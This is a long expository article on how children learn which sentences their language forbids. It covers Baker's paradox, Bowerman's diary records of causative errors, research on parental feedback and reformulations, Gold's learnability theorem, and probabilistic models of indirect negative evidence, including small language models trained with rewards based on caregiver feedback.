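# Indirect negative evidence in language acquisition and the debate over innate learning biases

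## How does anyone learn what not to say?

Indirect negative evidence is the absence of a form where a learner would expect to hear it, taken as a sign that the language does not allow the form. It is one answer to the puzzle of how people learn the limits of their own language, which English verbs of causing illustrate. "The water boiled" and "Dad boiled the water" are both good sentences, as are the matching pairs with "roll", "melt" and "break". The subject can name either the thing that changes or whoever caused the change. "The baby laughed" is good too, but "\*Mom laughed the baby" is not (the asterisk marks a sentence that speakers reject). Speakers have to say "Mom made the baby laugh", which linguists call a periphrastic causative because it uses a helping verb to express the causing. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) open *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language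 Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* with this contrast and ask how learners find out where the pattern stops, given that parents rarely correct children's grammar systematically.

### The errors, and how long they last

Children do say ungrammatical sentences. The best-known record comes from the psycholinguist Melissa Bowerman, who documented her two daughters' speech with tapes and a diary, closely from about age one to three and then for particular kinds of error into their teens. *The Acquisition of the English Causative Alternation*, by Bowerman and Croft, calls the girls C and E. At four, E wanted to hold a luminous toy under a lamp and asked, "Can I glow him?" At seven, C watched a magician working with scarves and reported that "he disappeared the green one". When E was three, she complained that everybody made her cry. Her father said he hadn't, and she insisted, "you just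 cried me". She clearly knew the adult construction, since she had just used it. Applying a pattern to a word that doesn't allow it, as she did, is called overgeneralisation.

Bowerman recorded 225 of these causative errors from C and 92 from E. They began at around age two, were most frequent between three and five, especially in C's speech, and continued at a lower rate until about twelve, after which they almost disappeared. C used "stay" causally, as in "stay the door open", at least 43 times between the ages of two and ten. She did this long after she knew "keep" and "leave" and usually used them, so the errors did not occur because she lacked the right word.

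Bowerman studied only her own two daughters, and she was listening for errors, so she was likely to notice them. Even so, she recorded 225 in ten years, or one every two or three weeks. This low rate may explain why a much denser set of recordings by Theakston and colleagues, cited in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, contained no errors of this type. Other evidence makes it unlikely that Bowerman's daughters were unusual. In *The retreat from transitive-causative overgeneralization errors*, Ambridge and Ambridge present a second English diary, with utterances such as "I'm dancing it", and argue that many of them suited the moment better than the adult wording would have. In *Testing a computational model of causative overgeneralizations*, Ambridge, Doherty and colleagues (2022) tested children between four and six and a half who were learning English, Hebrew,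 Hindi, Japanese or the Mayan language K'iche', and found some evidence of such errors in all five groups.

How the errors end is harder to explain than how they begin. One possibility is that the adult word replaces the child's. A girl who says "die it" keeps hearing "kill", whereas English has no single everyday verb for making something disappear, so "die it" should fade before "disappear it" does. Bowerman and Croft tested this by counting errors in the diaries in four-month periods from age two to twelve. In C's speech, the two kinds of error declined in parallel. E's errors roughly fit the prediction, but mostly because she made fewer errors like "die it" from the start. Bowerman and Croft suspect that hearing "kill" may even prolong the error by reminding the child that one word can mean "cause to die". They think the errors most likely end through repetition, as the child hears "disappear"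 without an object so often that she comes to use it that way too. They reached this explanation by ruling out others, and the diaries contain no direct test of it.

### Five patterns with holes in them

Other verbs differ in the way "boil" and "laugh" do. English has several alternations, which are pairs of constructions that many verbs can appear in with nearly the same meaning, but some verbs can appear in only one of the two. Similarly, some verbs cannot be made passive, and some adjectives cannot come before a noun.

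| Pattern | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The ball rolled / Linda rolled the ball | Mom laughed the baby |
| Dative | Give the book to her / give her the book | Donate the museum a painting |
| Locative | Load books onto the cart / load the cart with books | Fill salt into the shaker |
| Passive | The dog chased the cat / the cat was chased by the dog | An hour was lasted by the meeting |
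| Adjective before noun | The cat is hungry / the hungry cat | The asleep cat |

The dative has attracted the most argument. It has two forms, the prepositional dative ("give the book to her") and the double-object dative ("give her the book"). Meaning explains much of the restriction on which verbs can take the double-object form, because that form requires somebody to come to possess something. As Bowerman and Croft explain, "Mary baked John a cake" is fine because John is meant to end up with the cake, while "\*Jim washed Susan the dishes" is strange because Susan does not receive the dishes. By this rule, "say" and "whisper" should behave like "tell", since whispering also gets information to somebody, but they do not. Children miss the difference. C said "Don't say me that" at two, and another child in Bowerman's records asked at seven, "Shall I whisper you something?"

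Children make locative errors in both directions. E wanted to "fill some salt into the bear" (a bear-shaped salt shaker), where adults make the container the object of "fill". At two, she had waved an empty cup near her mother and said, "I poured you", where adults make the liquid the object of "pour".

"Asleep" belongs to a small class of adjectives, along with "afraid", "alone" and "awake", that can follow a verb but sound wrong before a noun. Yang (2015) points out in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence* that the sound of the word cannot explain this, since "the alert student" and "the aloof professor" are acceptable.

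### Baker's paradox

The linguist C. L. Baker turned examples like these into a general problem in 1979. He asked what function leads from a person's early experience of a language to that person's adult intuitions about it, a question quoted in *Baker's Paradox I* (2014) on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language. He called this the projection problem. Its sharper form, now known as Baker's paradox, comes from three claims that are each plausible but hard to reconcile.

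- **Productivity.** Learners extend patterns to words they have never heard in them. A child who hears "tell" and "promise" in both dative constructions will expect the same of other verbs.
- **Arbitrariness.** The exceptions look like accidents. Nothing obvious about giving and donating explains why "give the museum a painting" is good and "\*donate the museum a painting" is not.
- **No correction.** Nobody reliably tells children which of their sentences are wrong.

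If all three hold, a child will generalise too far, she will have no principle for working out the exceptions, and nobody will correct her. Yet she ends up with the same exceptions as everyone else.

Hearing more English does not always show a child her mistakes. Suppose she thinks "boil" can take an object but "melt" cannot. Her grammar allows too few sentences, and hearing "Mom melted the chocolate" is enough to correct it. Now suppose her grammar allows every sentence that adults accept, but also allows "Mom laughed the baby". Adults say only sentences they accept, so everything she hears will fit her grammar, however much she hears. Gold formalized a difficulty of this kind mathematically in 1967.

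The child cannot solve this problem by treating every sentence she has not heard as ungrammatical, either. She has not heard most of the grammatical sentences of English, so she would only be able to repeat what others had said.

A more careful policy would be Berwick's Subset Principle, which Lasnik and Lidz (2016) describe in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. When a learner's experience fits two grammars, and one allows only some of the sentences the other allows, she chooses the smaller, because only the smaller can conflict with something she later hears. This would work if children followed it, but a child who followed it strictly would never form a grammar that allows "Don't say me that", and it takes some effort to explain away the diaries that record such sentences.

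### What each answer gives up

Baker's own answer was that children do not form productive rules, at least for the troublesome patterns. Watkins, in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, reviews his proposal that children are innately unable to form rules that positive evidence could never correct. Baker distinguished "benign" errors, which later experience can correct, from "embarrassing" ones, which it cannot, and his learner makes only benign ones. Bowerman (1983), in *How do children avoid constructing an overly general grammar*, compared such innatist proposals with what children say. Her daughters made dative and causative errors of the embarrassing kind.

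In his 1989 book *Learnability and Cognition*, Steven Pinker argued that the exceptions fall into narrow classes of meaning and so are not arbitrary. Verbs for a manner of moving, such as "roll" and "slide", take the causative pattern, but verbs for a direction of moving, such as "fall" and "rise", and verbs for going out of existence do not. In his account, children generalise only within a class in which they have already heard a verb alternate, so they never form an overly broad rule that they would have to unlearn. He proposed that some of their errors come from misunderstanding what a verb means, and that others are one-off inventions that their grammar does not allow.

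The diaries are hard to reconcile with this account. Forty-three causal uses of "stay" do not look like one-off inventions, and C and E used "go" and "come" without an object just as adults do, so they are unlikely to have mistaken the verbs' meanings. Pinker countered that children must sense that the causative pattern is for direct, physical causing, because they seldom say things like "she sang me", where one person gets another to act, although such events are common in their daily lives. Bowerman and Croft replied by counting every occasion on which the girls spoke of causing such an action, whether correctly with "make" or incorrectly without it. C used the wrong form in 14 of 20 cases and E in 6 of 11, compared with 45 of 61 and 26 of 34 for verbs of directed motion. The girls rarely said "she sang me" because they rarely talked about making people sing. The numbers are small, and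 a listening mother will have noticed errors more readily than correct sentences, but that bias should affect both kinds of verb alike.

Yang also denies that the restriction on "asleep" and similar adjectives is arbitrary. They behave like words such as "here" and "out", which do not go before nouns either, and he argues that a child can discover this from the sentences she hears.

Other researchers dispute the claim that children are not corrected. Parents may seldom say "that's wrong", but they often reword what a child has just said, and the child might learn from the rewording. Rewording is unlikely to be the full explanation, since adults also reject "\*The funny clown chuckled Lisa", and probably few of them ever had a parent correct their use of "chuckle".

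Proponents of indirect negative evidence can accept all three claims. They reject an unstated step in the argument, from "nobody corrects the child" to "the child has no evidence against a sentence". If a child hears "laugh" hundreds of times and never with an object, she may be able to use that absence as evidence that the verb doesn't take one.

### Four kinds of evidence

Pearl and Mis (2016), in *The Role of Indirect Positive Evidence in Syntactic Acquisition*, classify evidence by whether it concerns forms that are in the language or missing from it, and by whether the learner has to infer anything. This gives four kinds of evidence, illustrated below with "laugh".

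- **Positive evidence** consists of the sentences the learner hears, which show what the language allows. "The baby laughed" shows that "laugh" can do without an object.
- **Direct negative evidence** is a response to the learner's own utterance that marks it, openly or by implication, as wrong. A child says "Don't laugh me" and her father answers, "Don't make you laugh?"
- **Indirect negative evidence** is the absence of a form where the learner would expect it. The child hears "laugh" again and again, often where someone is causing the laughter, and never hears "laughed the baby".
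- **Indirect positive evidence** consists of sentences of other kinds that make an unheard form more likely to be allowed. "Dad boiled the water" and "Linda rolled the ball" suggest that "laugh" might take an object as well.

Researchers divide direct from indirect negative evidence in different ways. Pearl and Mis reserve "direct negative" for cases where someone explicitly tells the learner what not to say, while Bowerman and Croft mention parents' rewordings under indirect negative evidence. Rewordings belong more naturally with direct evidence, because they respond to something the child has said, whereas a form can be absent from what she hears whether or not she speaks.

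Indirect positive evidence leads the child astray with "laugh", but it also helps her recover. Pearl and Mis observe in a footnote that the expectations a learner forms from indirect positive evidence can in turn give her indirect negative evidence. The child would have no reason to notice that she never hears "laughed the baby" if "boil" and "roll" had not led her to expect it.

Yang traces the idea of indirect negative evidence to Noam Chomsky's 1981 work, as do Lasnik and Lidz. Chomsky suggested that a learner might rule out a structure, without being corrected, because it doesn't appear where expected. He is also the linguist most closely associated with the view that much of grammar is innate, so the proposal did not begin as an attack on that view, though many later writers have used it as one.

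### What "innate learning bias" means

A learning bias is anything that makes a learner favour some generalisations over others before there is enough data to choose between them. Pearl and Mis use the term in this broad sense and distinguish two kinds of bias. One kind restricts the hypotheses that the learner considers, as when a child chooses between two grammatical categories for a word and never considers a third. The other is part of the procedure by which she updates her beliefs, for instance by weighing probabilities. Learners must have some bias because, as Lasnik and Lidz stress, any finite collection of sentences is compatible with infinitely many languages, and a learner without preferences would have no reason to settle on one.

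Whether a bias is innate is a separate question from whether it is specific to language. A child might learn a bias about verbs from the first few hundred verbs she acquires, and that bias would be specific to language but not innate. Pinker's theory includes a bias that is both, a rule that whatever the verb describes as affected becomes its direct object. A tendency to grow suspicious when something expected keeps failing to happen could be innate without being specific to language. The debate over "innateness" in this field is mostly about innate biases that are specific to language.

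Two sorts of learning bias can lead a child to prefer smaller grammars. Lasnik and Lidz explain that in Berwick's version, the Subset Principle has to be part of the child's equipment for learning grammar. A learner who reasons by probability reaches a similar preference without that principle, by comparing how well each grammar predicts what she has heard. Researchers might be able to observe one difference between the two learners. Berwick's principle makes a single all-or-nothing choice, whereas the preference based on probability starts weak and strengthens with each sentence that fits both grammars.

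## Do parents' responses tell children which sentences are wrong?

The claim that nobody reliably corrects children's grammar was influential long before there was much evidence for it. In *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995) call the evidence slim: a few anecdotes, the fact that nobody had clearly shown otherwise, and one study by the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970).

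Brown and Hanlon studied recordings of three American children known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. They asked whether parents said things like "that's right" more often after grammatical sentences than after ungrammatical ones, and whether parents understood the grammatical sentences better, judging by their replies. They found no real difference on either count. Parents' approval depended instead on whether the sentence was true. "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" got the reply "That's right", whereas Adam's grammatical "Walt Disney comes on on Tuesday" drew disapproval because the programme was on another day.

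However, parents can react to an error without judging it, and in the 1980s researchers began to count these subtler reactions. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984) recorded mothers talking with children aged two to five. They confirmed that explicit approval did not depend on grammar, but found that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21% of their children's ungrammatical sentences, often correcting the mistake, and about 12% of the grammatical ones. The difference disappeared with older children. Bohannon and Stanowicz (1988) excluded exact repetitions and found that adults reworded 15% of ungrammatical sentences. They concluded that if conversation supplies corrective feedback, many of the innate constraints that linguists had proposed become unnecessary.

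### How many repetitions would a child need?

Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, replied that nobody had explained how a child could use feedback like this. He called it noisy, because each type of response follows both good and bad sentences and only the proportions differ. His best-known claim is that the difference is so weak that a child would have to say the same sentence, word for word, at least 85 times to be reasonably sure it was ungrammatical.

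The rates from Hirsh-Pasek and her colleagues show how a number of that size can arise. Suppose a child starts with no idea whether her sentence is good. If her mother repeats 21% of bad sentences and 12% of good ones, each repetition multiplies the odds that the sentence is bad by 0.21/0.12, or 1.75. Each time her mother doesn't repeat it, those odds shrink by about a tenth (0.79/0.88). Even a bad sentence usually goes unrepeated, so the child loses most of what she gains. On average, saying a bad sentence once raises the logarithm of the odds by

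$$0.21\ln\frac{0.21}{0.12}+0.79\ln\frac{0.79}{0.88}\approx 0.032.$$

To be 95% confident, the child needs odds of 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94, so she has to say the sentence about 91 times. This is close to 85 partly by luck, since 99% confidence would take about 140. The gap between the two rates matters more than the confidence level. If the mother repeated 16% of good sentences instead of 12%, the child would need about 340 attempts to be 95% confident.

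Even this calculation overestimates what the child can work out, because it assumes she knows both percentages. To find out that her mother repeats 12% of good sentences, she would first have to know which of her sentences were good.

No child says "you just cried me" 91 times, but she may not need to if she can count different sentences with the same mistake towards the 91. Young English-speaking children often leave out articles, as in "See ball". Morgan and colleagues counted 2,077 such omissions in recordings of Adam between the ages of two and a half and three and a half, or about 36 an hour. If Adam treated them all as one mistake, and his mother's responses to correct and incorrect sentences differed as much as those in the 1984 study, he could have reached 91 in about two and a half hours.

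Pooling works much less well for the verbs in Baker's paradox. At the rate in Bowerman's diary, her daughter C would have needed about four years to make 91 causative errors, although the diary must have missed some. The child also can't pool all her causative sentences, because most of them are grammatical. Her parents' responses to "Dad boiled the water" would cancel out their responses to "Mom laughed the baby". She has to keep a separate count for each verb or class of verbs, and which verbs belong together is a large part of what she is trying to learn.

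### Which parents, which children, which errors?

Marcus's second argument is that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. The evidence is clearest for age. Morgan and colleagues note that in several studies, parents' rewording of two-year-olds' sentences depended on whether the sentences were grammatical, but this link was weak or absent with older children. C and her sister made most of their causative errors between three and five, after the link had largely faded.

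The rates also vary with the type of error. When Adam, Eve and Sarah left out an article, adults supplied it, or another suitable word such as "my", between 35% and 41% of the time. This is more than twice the 15% that Bohannon and Stanowicz found for errors in general. Since missing articles make up a large share of children's errors, Morgan and colleagues infer that adults reword some other errors very rarely. When children made mistakes with the auxiliary verb in questions, such as "What dat come from?", adults supplied a corrected question only 8% of the time for Adam and 6% for Sarah.

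Families differ too, and the largest differences may be between communities. Elinor Ochs, an anthropologist who worked in Samoa, reported that adults there seldom guessed what a small child meant and reworded it for her. They more often ignored what she said or asked her to repeat it. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) made day-long recordings of ten children under about three in a Tseltal Mayan village in southern Mexico. People rarely spoke directly to these children, yet the children seemed to babble, say their first words and combine words at roughly the usual ages. These milestones are coarse, and we can't tell from them how Tseltal children stop overgeneralising verbs. Still, if children needed rewordings to learn grammar, those in such communities ought to have serious trouble with it, and no one has reported that they do.

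Marcus also argued that the feedback may be an artefact of how researchers sort replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so when they repeat a child's sentence exactly, that sentence was probably grammatical, whether or not they noticed its grammar. The association between exact repetition and grammatical sentences is real, but it comes from the parents' own competence, and researchers can see it only by comparing each reply with the child's previous sentence.

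### Rewordings that point at the mistake

The calculation that produced the figure of 85 records only whether a reply repeats the child's sentence. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark objected in 2003 that some replies contain much more information. In one of their examples, a boy called Abe says, "I want butter mine." His father tells him to hand it over and says, "I'll put butter on it." Abe then says, "I need butter on it." The father's reply is a reformulation, an adult's conventional rewording of what a child has just said wrongly. It keeps the child's meaning but changes the form, so the two sentences differ where the child made the error. A child who notices this doesn't need to gather statistics over dozens of attempts.

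To interpret the difference as a correction, the child must also assume what Eve Clark calls the principle of contrast, that speakers who choose a different form normally mean something different. If the father plainly means what Abe meant but uses different words, Abe's words were probably not the right ones.

Chouinard and Eve Clark examined recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. The parents reformulated errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences that contained no error. They reformulated most for the youngest children, who made the most errors. Within each language, they reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax at similar rates. That partly answers Marcus's point about types of error, although four broad categories could hide large differences between, say, missing articles and misused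 verbs. The decline in reformulations with age supports him. Five children is also a very small sample, and parents who allow researchers to record them for years may be unusually attentive.

The children showed that they were listening to the reformulations. Sometimes they repeated the corrected part in their next turn, as Abe did, acknowledged the rewording with a "yeah", or took up new information from it. When the adult had misunderstood, they rejected the reformulation. These rejections are good evidence that children treat a reformulation as the adult's interpretation of what they meant. It is harder to establish whether they also treat it as a correction of how they said it.

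Morgan and colleagues doubt that a child could learn from her parents' rewordings which of her sentences are wrong. If she says, "He turned the light on", her father may well answer, "Yes, he turned on the light." His answer has the same form as a correction, but her sentence was grammatical. She might discover this by hearing other people say "turned the light on", but that would also give her evidence that rewordings are not corrections. Adults reword their own sentences too. Morgan and colleagues argue that a child would need a strong innate bias to keep believing that a rewording marks an error, and feedback was supposed to make that kind of bias unnecessary.

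### Do the errors go away?

In 1997, Matthew Saxton tested whether correction teaches children anything that ordinary exposure does not. He taught 36 five-year-olds six invented verbs with irregular past tenses. A child who doesn't know the irregular form will usually add "-ed", as in "breaked", so Saxton could predict the error. Each child heard some of the irregular forms immediately after making the error, and others without having made one. The children used the correct form more often, and repeated the error less often, when they had heard the correct form right after their own mistake. Saxton's explanation is that hearing the two forms side by side shows the child that they are competing ways to say the same thing.

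This study is the cleanest evidence that children can use direct negative evidence, because the verbs were new and every child experienced both conditions. But it measured only immediate effects, on words that each have one right past tense. A verb like "disappear" is harder for the child. If a child says "You disappeared the rabbit" and a parent replies "You made the rabbit disappear", the reply could be a correction or just another way to say the same thing, since "Dad boiled the water" and "Dad made the water boil" are both possible.

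Morgan and colleagues looked for lasting effects in the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah. They collected more than 9,000 uses of nouns that need an article or a similar word. They then compared what the children did after an omission was followed by a reformulation that supplied the article with what they did after a neutral reply that continued the conversation. If reformulations work as corrections, children should use more articles after them than after neutral replies. Adam included the article in his next noun phrase that needed one 23% of the time after a reformulation and 34% after a neutral reply, and Eve did so 29% and 37% of the time. When the researchers looked only at repeated uses of the same noun, the type of reply made no reliable difference.

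They then borrowed a method from economics, where a "leading indicator" is a quantity whose past values help predict another's future values. After removing the upward trend in each child's grammar, they tested whether the rate of reformulation in earlier weeks predicted the use of articles later. It did for all three children, but mostly in the wrong direction, with more reformulations followed by fewer articles. They found much the same pattern for Adam and Sarah in more than 4,000 questions beginning with words like "what" and "where", but had too few recordings of Eve for this analysis.

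They suggest that children hear reformulations as alternatives, roughly "that was one way to say it, and here is another." This would help a child add a good form to her repertoire without leading her to drop the bad one. It fits a result they cite from Farrar (1992). Children just under two were two to three times as likely to imitate a small grammatical word or ending when it came in a corrective reply, but they were also three times as likely to repeat their original mistake.

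The study is a serious problem for the idea that reformulations work quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they do harm or have no long-term effect. It covered three children, whose parents were free to choose when to reword. Parents may reword more in weeks when a child is attempting harder sentences, and she would then make more errors regardless of their replies. For articles, the analysis covered delays of up to 12 weeks, and the relationship turned positive for Eve and Sarah at the longest delays that showed an effect. That analysis also used a very lenient statistical threshold for keeping an effect, because the samples were small.

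Saxton, Backley and Gallaway (2005) also used a 12-week lag, recording 12 two-year-olds twice and examining 13 kinds of error. Corrective replies at the first recording were associated with better grammar at the second for three of the 13. Hearing the correct forms at other times had no such association. These results give some support for lasting effects, but they also suggest that for most errors the effect is absent or too small to detect in this way.

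### Feedback as a training signal

Newer work has much more data. Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, trained a program to judge whether a child's utterance is grammatical in its context, which researchers had previously done by hand. Fourtassi (2026), in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, reports that they applied it to 276,200 utterances from 321 children. At least 40% of the errors they analysed left out something obligatory. In one of Fourtassi's examples, a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver asks "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk". Omissions like this make up a large share of children's errors, so the average rate of feedback is a poor guide to how caregivers respond to errors like "Don't giggle me".

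Researchers can't withhold one kind of response from a child for years to see its effect, so in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) used small language models, programs that learn to predict the next word, as stand-ins for children. They first trained the models on up to ten million words that caregivers had said to children. For each kind of caregiver response, they then trained a second program on real conversations to predict how a caregiver would respond to a child's utterance. This program scored sentences that the language models produced, giving higher rewards to those a caregiver would probably have understood or been pleased by. The models then adjusted to earn more reward.

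| Caregiver response behind the reward | Change in grammatical sentences, 1 million words | Change, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Asks for clarification (counted against the sentence) | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledges ("okay", "yeah") | +1.7, not significant | +1.7, not significant |
| Responds with warmth or approval | −3.8 | −3.1 |
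| Stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The best signal in the table is close to the one Marcus dismissed as an artefact. Caregivers reuse the structure of children's grammatical sentences more than that of ungrammatical ones because they themselves speak grammatically. This difference helped the models even though no one was trying to teach them, so an artefact can evidently carry information. But Liu and colleagues used software that could already identify word classes, such as pronoun and verb, and measured reuse by comparing sequences of these classes. A child would have to make the comparison herself during a conversation.

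The worst signal was how closely a caregiver's reply kept to the child's meaning. Liu and colleagues had expected replies to stay closer when the child spoke well, since the caregiver would have understood her. They suspect that reformulations made the signal unreliable, because a parent who rewords a mistake also preserves its meaning, and the reward then counts the mistake as a success. If so, a learner who takes reformulations for approval gets worse. The experiment can't test Chouinard and Eve Clark's proposal, since the models received only a score for each whole sentence, not the corrected words.

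None of these rewards reliably improved the models on tests of grammatical knowledge, which measure whether a model assigns a higher probability to "The dogs in the park are jumping" than to "The dog in the park are jumping". In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) had found that clarification requests alone had the same effect, making the models speak more grammatically without improving their test scores. The models may have learned to prefer safer sentences without learning any new restriction. Fourtassi points out that the tests target different errors from those children make, so the matter remains open.

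### Errors that nobody gets to correct

Even if children noticed and perfectly understood every reformulation, they could learn from them only about sentences they had said. Morgan and colleagues distinguish corrective evidence, which follows an error, from cautionary evidence, which would warn the learner before she makes one. Gold's mathematical learner could receive warnings about any sentence, but parents don't present children with ungrammatical sentences and tell them that they are ungrammatical.

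Feedback could replace innate biases only in explaining how children stop making errors, and children make only a tiny fraction of the errors that are logically possible. The standard example concerns questions formed from sentences like "The man who is running is coming". A child might in principle move the first "is" to the front and ask, "Is the man who running is coming?" When Crain and Nakayama (1987) prompted children between three and five to ask questions of this type, none of them moved the wrong verb. If children never make this error, their parents have nothing to reformulate, and something else must keep the children from making it.

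Researchers disagree about how many errors children never make. MacWhinney, in *Item-based Constructions and the Logical Problem*, accepts that parents don't provide the overt correction that Gold had in mind, but he collected violations of a constraint that children supposedly always obey. English speakers can't question a noun while leaving its adjective behind, yet a boy called Seth asked, "What am I cooking on a hot?", where the answer was "stove". Seth produced nine such questions between the ages of three and five. MacWhinney therefore prefers to speak of low-error rather than error-free learning. But rare errors are little better than absent ones for a theory based on feedback, because they give parents very few chances to respond.

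## Why can the absence of a form count against it?

Parents can't reword a mistake that their child never makes, but the child also hears thousands of sentences in which nobody else makes it. Whether she can conclude anything from its absence is partly a mathematical question. For years, many linguists believed that E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that she could not.

### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and a sentence as a finite string of words. In his model, a learner receives sentences one at a time and guesses a language after each. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. There is no limit on how long this takes, and the learner needn't know when it has reached that point.

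Gold compared two sources of information. A *text* is an endless sequence of sentences from the language, in any order and with any repetitions, that includes every sentence of the language at least once. An *informant* labels every possible string of words as belonging to the language or not.

Learning is easy in principle with an informant, who labels strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. The learner lists the possible grammars and always guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Any wrong grammar ahead of the right one mislabels some string, and the learner drops that grammar when the informant reaches the string. In *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, Alexander Clark and Lappin (2010) point out that this procedure would work for any human language, as far as linguists know, but that no child has such an informant.

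With a text, the learner is much worse off. Gold proved that if a class of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify all the languages in the class from text. The theorem has to be about classes because any single language is trivial to learn. A learner who always guesses English will be right about English. The class of all finite languages is also learnable. The learner can guess that the language contains only the sentences she has heard so far, and she will be right once she has heard them all. But this method fails for an infinite language, and no other method works for every finite language and an infinite one as well.

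*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) proves a more general version, which needs only a chain of ever larger languages and one language that combines them all. For example, Language 1 could allow at most one "very" before an adjective, Language 2 at most two, and so on, while the Unlimited Language allows any number. An opponent chooses the sentences and tries to make the learner fail.

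1. The opponent uses only sentences of Language 1, repeating them until the learner guesses Language 1. If she never does, he continues like this forever, and she has failed to learn Language 1.
2. Once she guesses Language 1, he brings in sentences with two "very"s and continues until she guesses Language 2. Everything he said earlier also belongs to Language 2, so he has broken no rule.
3. He goes on to Language 3, Language 4 and so on. If the learner gets stuck at any stage, he stays there, and she has failed to learn that language.
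4. If she never gets stuck, she changes her guess infinitely often. But the whole sequence is then a proper text for the Unlimited Language, and she has never settled on it.

The learner's memory, intelligence and preferences make no difference to this proof, and neither does the complexity of the languages. Children would still face the problem if their grammars were finite automata, which are among the simplest devices for describing a language. MacWhinney suggests that this would avoid the problem, but finite automata can describe every finite language and many infinite ones, and Gold proved that such a class can't be learned from text. The fact that no human language is finite doesn't help either, since all the languages in Johnson's chain could be infinite.

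### The opponent's advantage

The opponent wins because he can delay any sentence as long as he likes, provided he uses it eventually, so the learner can never infer from a sentence's absence that it is ungrammatical. In *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi give the example of a child who has heard "went" countless times and "goed" never, and who would reasonably conclude that "goed" isn't English. Gold's learner can't safely draw that conclusion, because she must also succeed with a text in which "goed" is correct but first appears after a billion uses of "went".

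Some philosophers have replied to Gold that children have indirect negative evidence. Johnson shows that this doesn't refute Gold's theorem, which covers every possible learner, including those who treat a form's absence as evidence against it. For example, a learner might abandon the larger of two languages whenever she hears 1,000 sentences in a row without one that only the larger language allows. An opponent who chooses what she hears can present 1,000 other sentences before each such sentence, so that she keeps changing her mind.

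Johnson himself objects that children don't face such an opponent. A theory of acquisition has to explain how almost any child, in almost any normal surroundings, learns something close to the local language within a few years. He cites an estimate that this takes about 4.28 million sentences. If a learner had to succeed with every possible text within that limit, she couldn't reliably learn even a class of two languages if they shared some sentences, because the opponent could present only the shared ones until time ran out. Gold's criterion avoids this problem by giving the learner unlimited time. It is therefore far stricter than real life about the order of sentences but far more lenient about time, so success or failure by Gold's criterion doesn't imply the same in real life, or the reverse.

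The theorem also doesn't show that children must begin with a short list of possible grammars, although people often cite it for that. In *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, Alexander Clark and Lappin (2013) separate the languages a learner can consider from those she can learn from every text. They describe a learner who expects short sentences to come before longer ones. When she hears her first six-word sentence, she concludes that any shorter sentence she hasn't yet heard is ungrammatical. If one turns up later, she stops generalising and just lists what she hears. Gold's standard requires her to succeed on every text, including those that are out of order, so by that standard she can learn only finite languages. Yet she considers a vast range of infinite languages, and by treating absence as evidence she learns any of them correctly when the sentences arrive in the order she expects.

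### Replacing the opponent with chance

Children don't hear sentences in order of length, but a learner can benefit from a weaker regularity. In *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) assumed that each sentence has a stable probability of occurring. His learner works through possible grammars and chooses the most probable one given the sentences so far. The learner can succeed from positive evidence alone if it only has to do so with a probability approaching certainty. Horning studied context-free grammars, which he doubted were adequate for human languages, and he ignored meaning.

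In 1988, Dana Angluin extended this kind of result to much larger classes of languages. She also showed that Gold's negative results return if the learner has to succeed whatever the probabilities are, because an opponent who can no longer delay a sentence can make it extremely improbable instead. The learner therefore needs some idea of how often a sentence would occur if the language allowed it. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) gives the learner a way to calculate a minimum probability for any sentence in any language under consideration. The learner can use that minimum to work out how long to wait before treating a sentence's absence as evidence against it.

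*Learning from positive data* analyses a learner who weighs hypotheses by their probability. If she sees only correct examples, her expected error is only slightly higher than if she sees a mixture of correct examples and incorrect ones labelled as such.

Chater and Vitányi make the weakest assumptions about speech. They require only that some computable process, which may include an element of chance, produces what the learner hears. Their learner looks for the shortest computer program that could reproduce everything she has heard, and gives more weight to predictions from shorter programs. Suppose she tries to predict each next word, and let $\Delta_j$ be the average probability she gives to ungrammatical continuations at word $j$. Chater and Vitányi prove that

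$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\Delta_j \le \frac{K(\mu)}{\log_2 e}\approx 0.69\,K(\mu),$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that captures how the speakers produce their sentences. The right-hand side is finite, so even if the learner listens forever, she can expect to make only a limited number of overgeneralisations. The reason is that every bit of probability she gives to impossible continuations is probability she can't give to the words that do come, so a grammar that allows too much keeps predicting badly.

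The theorem counters the claim that no amount of positive evidence could be enough, but it gives little indication of how fast a child could learn. If the shortest program were a million bits long, the theorem would permit about 690,000 errors. It also assumes that speakers never make mistakes. As Chater and Vitányi acknowledge, no computer could carry out the learner's calculations, so the learner is not a realistic model of a child.

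### Having the evidence and finding the grammar

Alexander Clark and Lappin draw a broader conclusion from these results, arguing in the 2010 paper that the problem of negative evidence "largely disappears" once sentences have stable probabilities. They add that linguistics is the only field that regards a lack of negative examples as a serious difficulty. Their book, *Linguistic nativism and the poverty of the stimulus* (2011), devotes a chapter to a formal model of indirect negative evidence.

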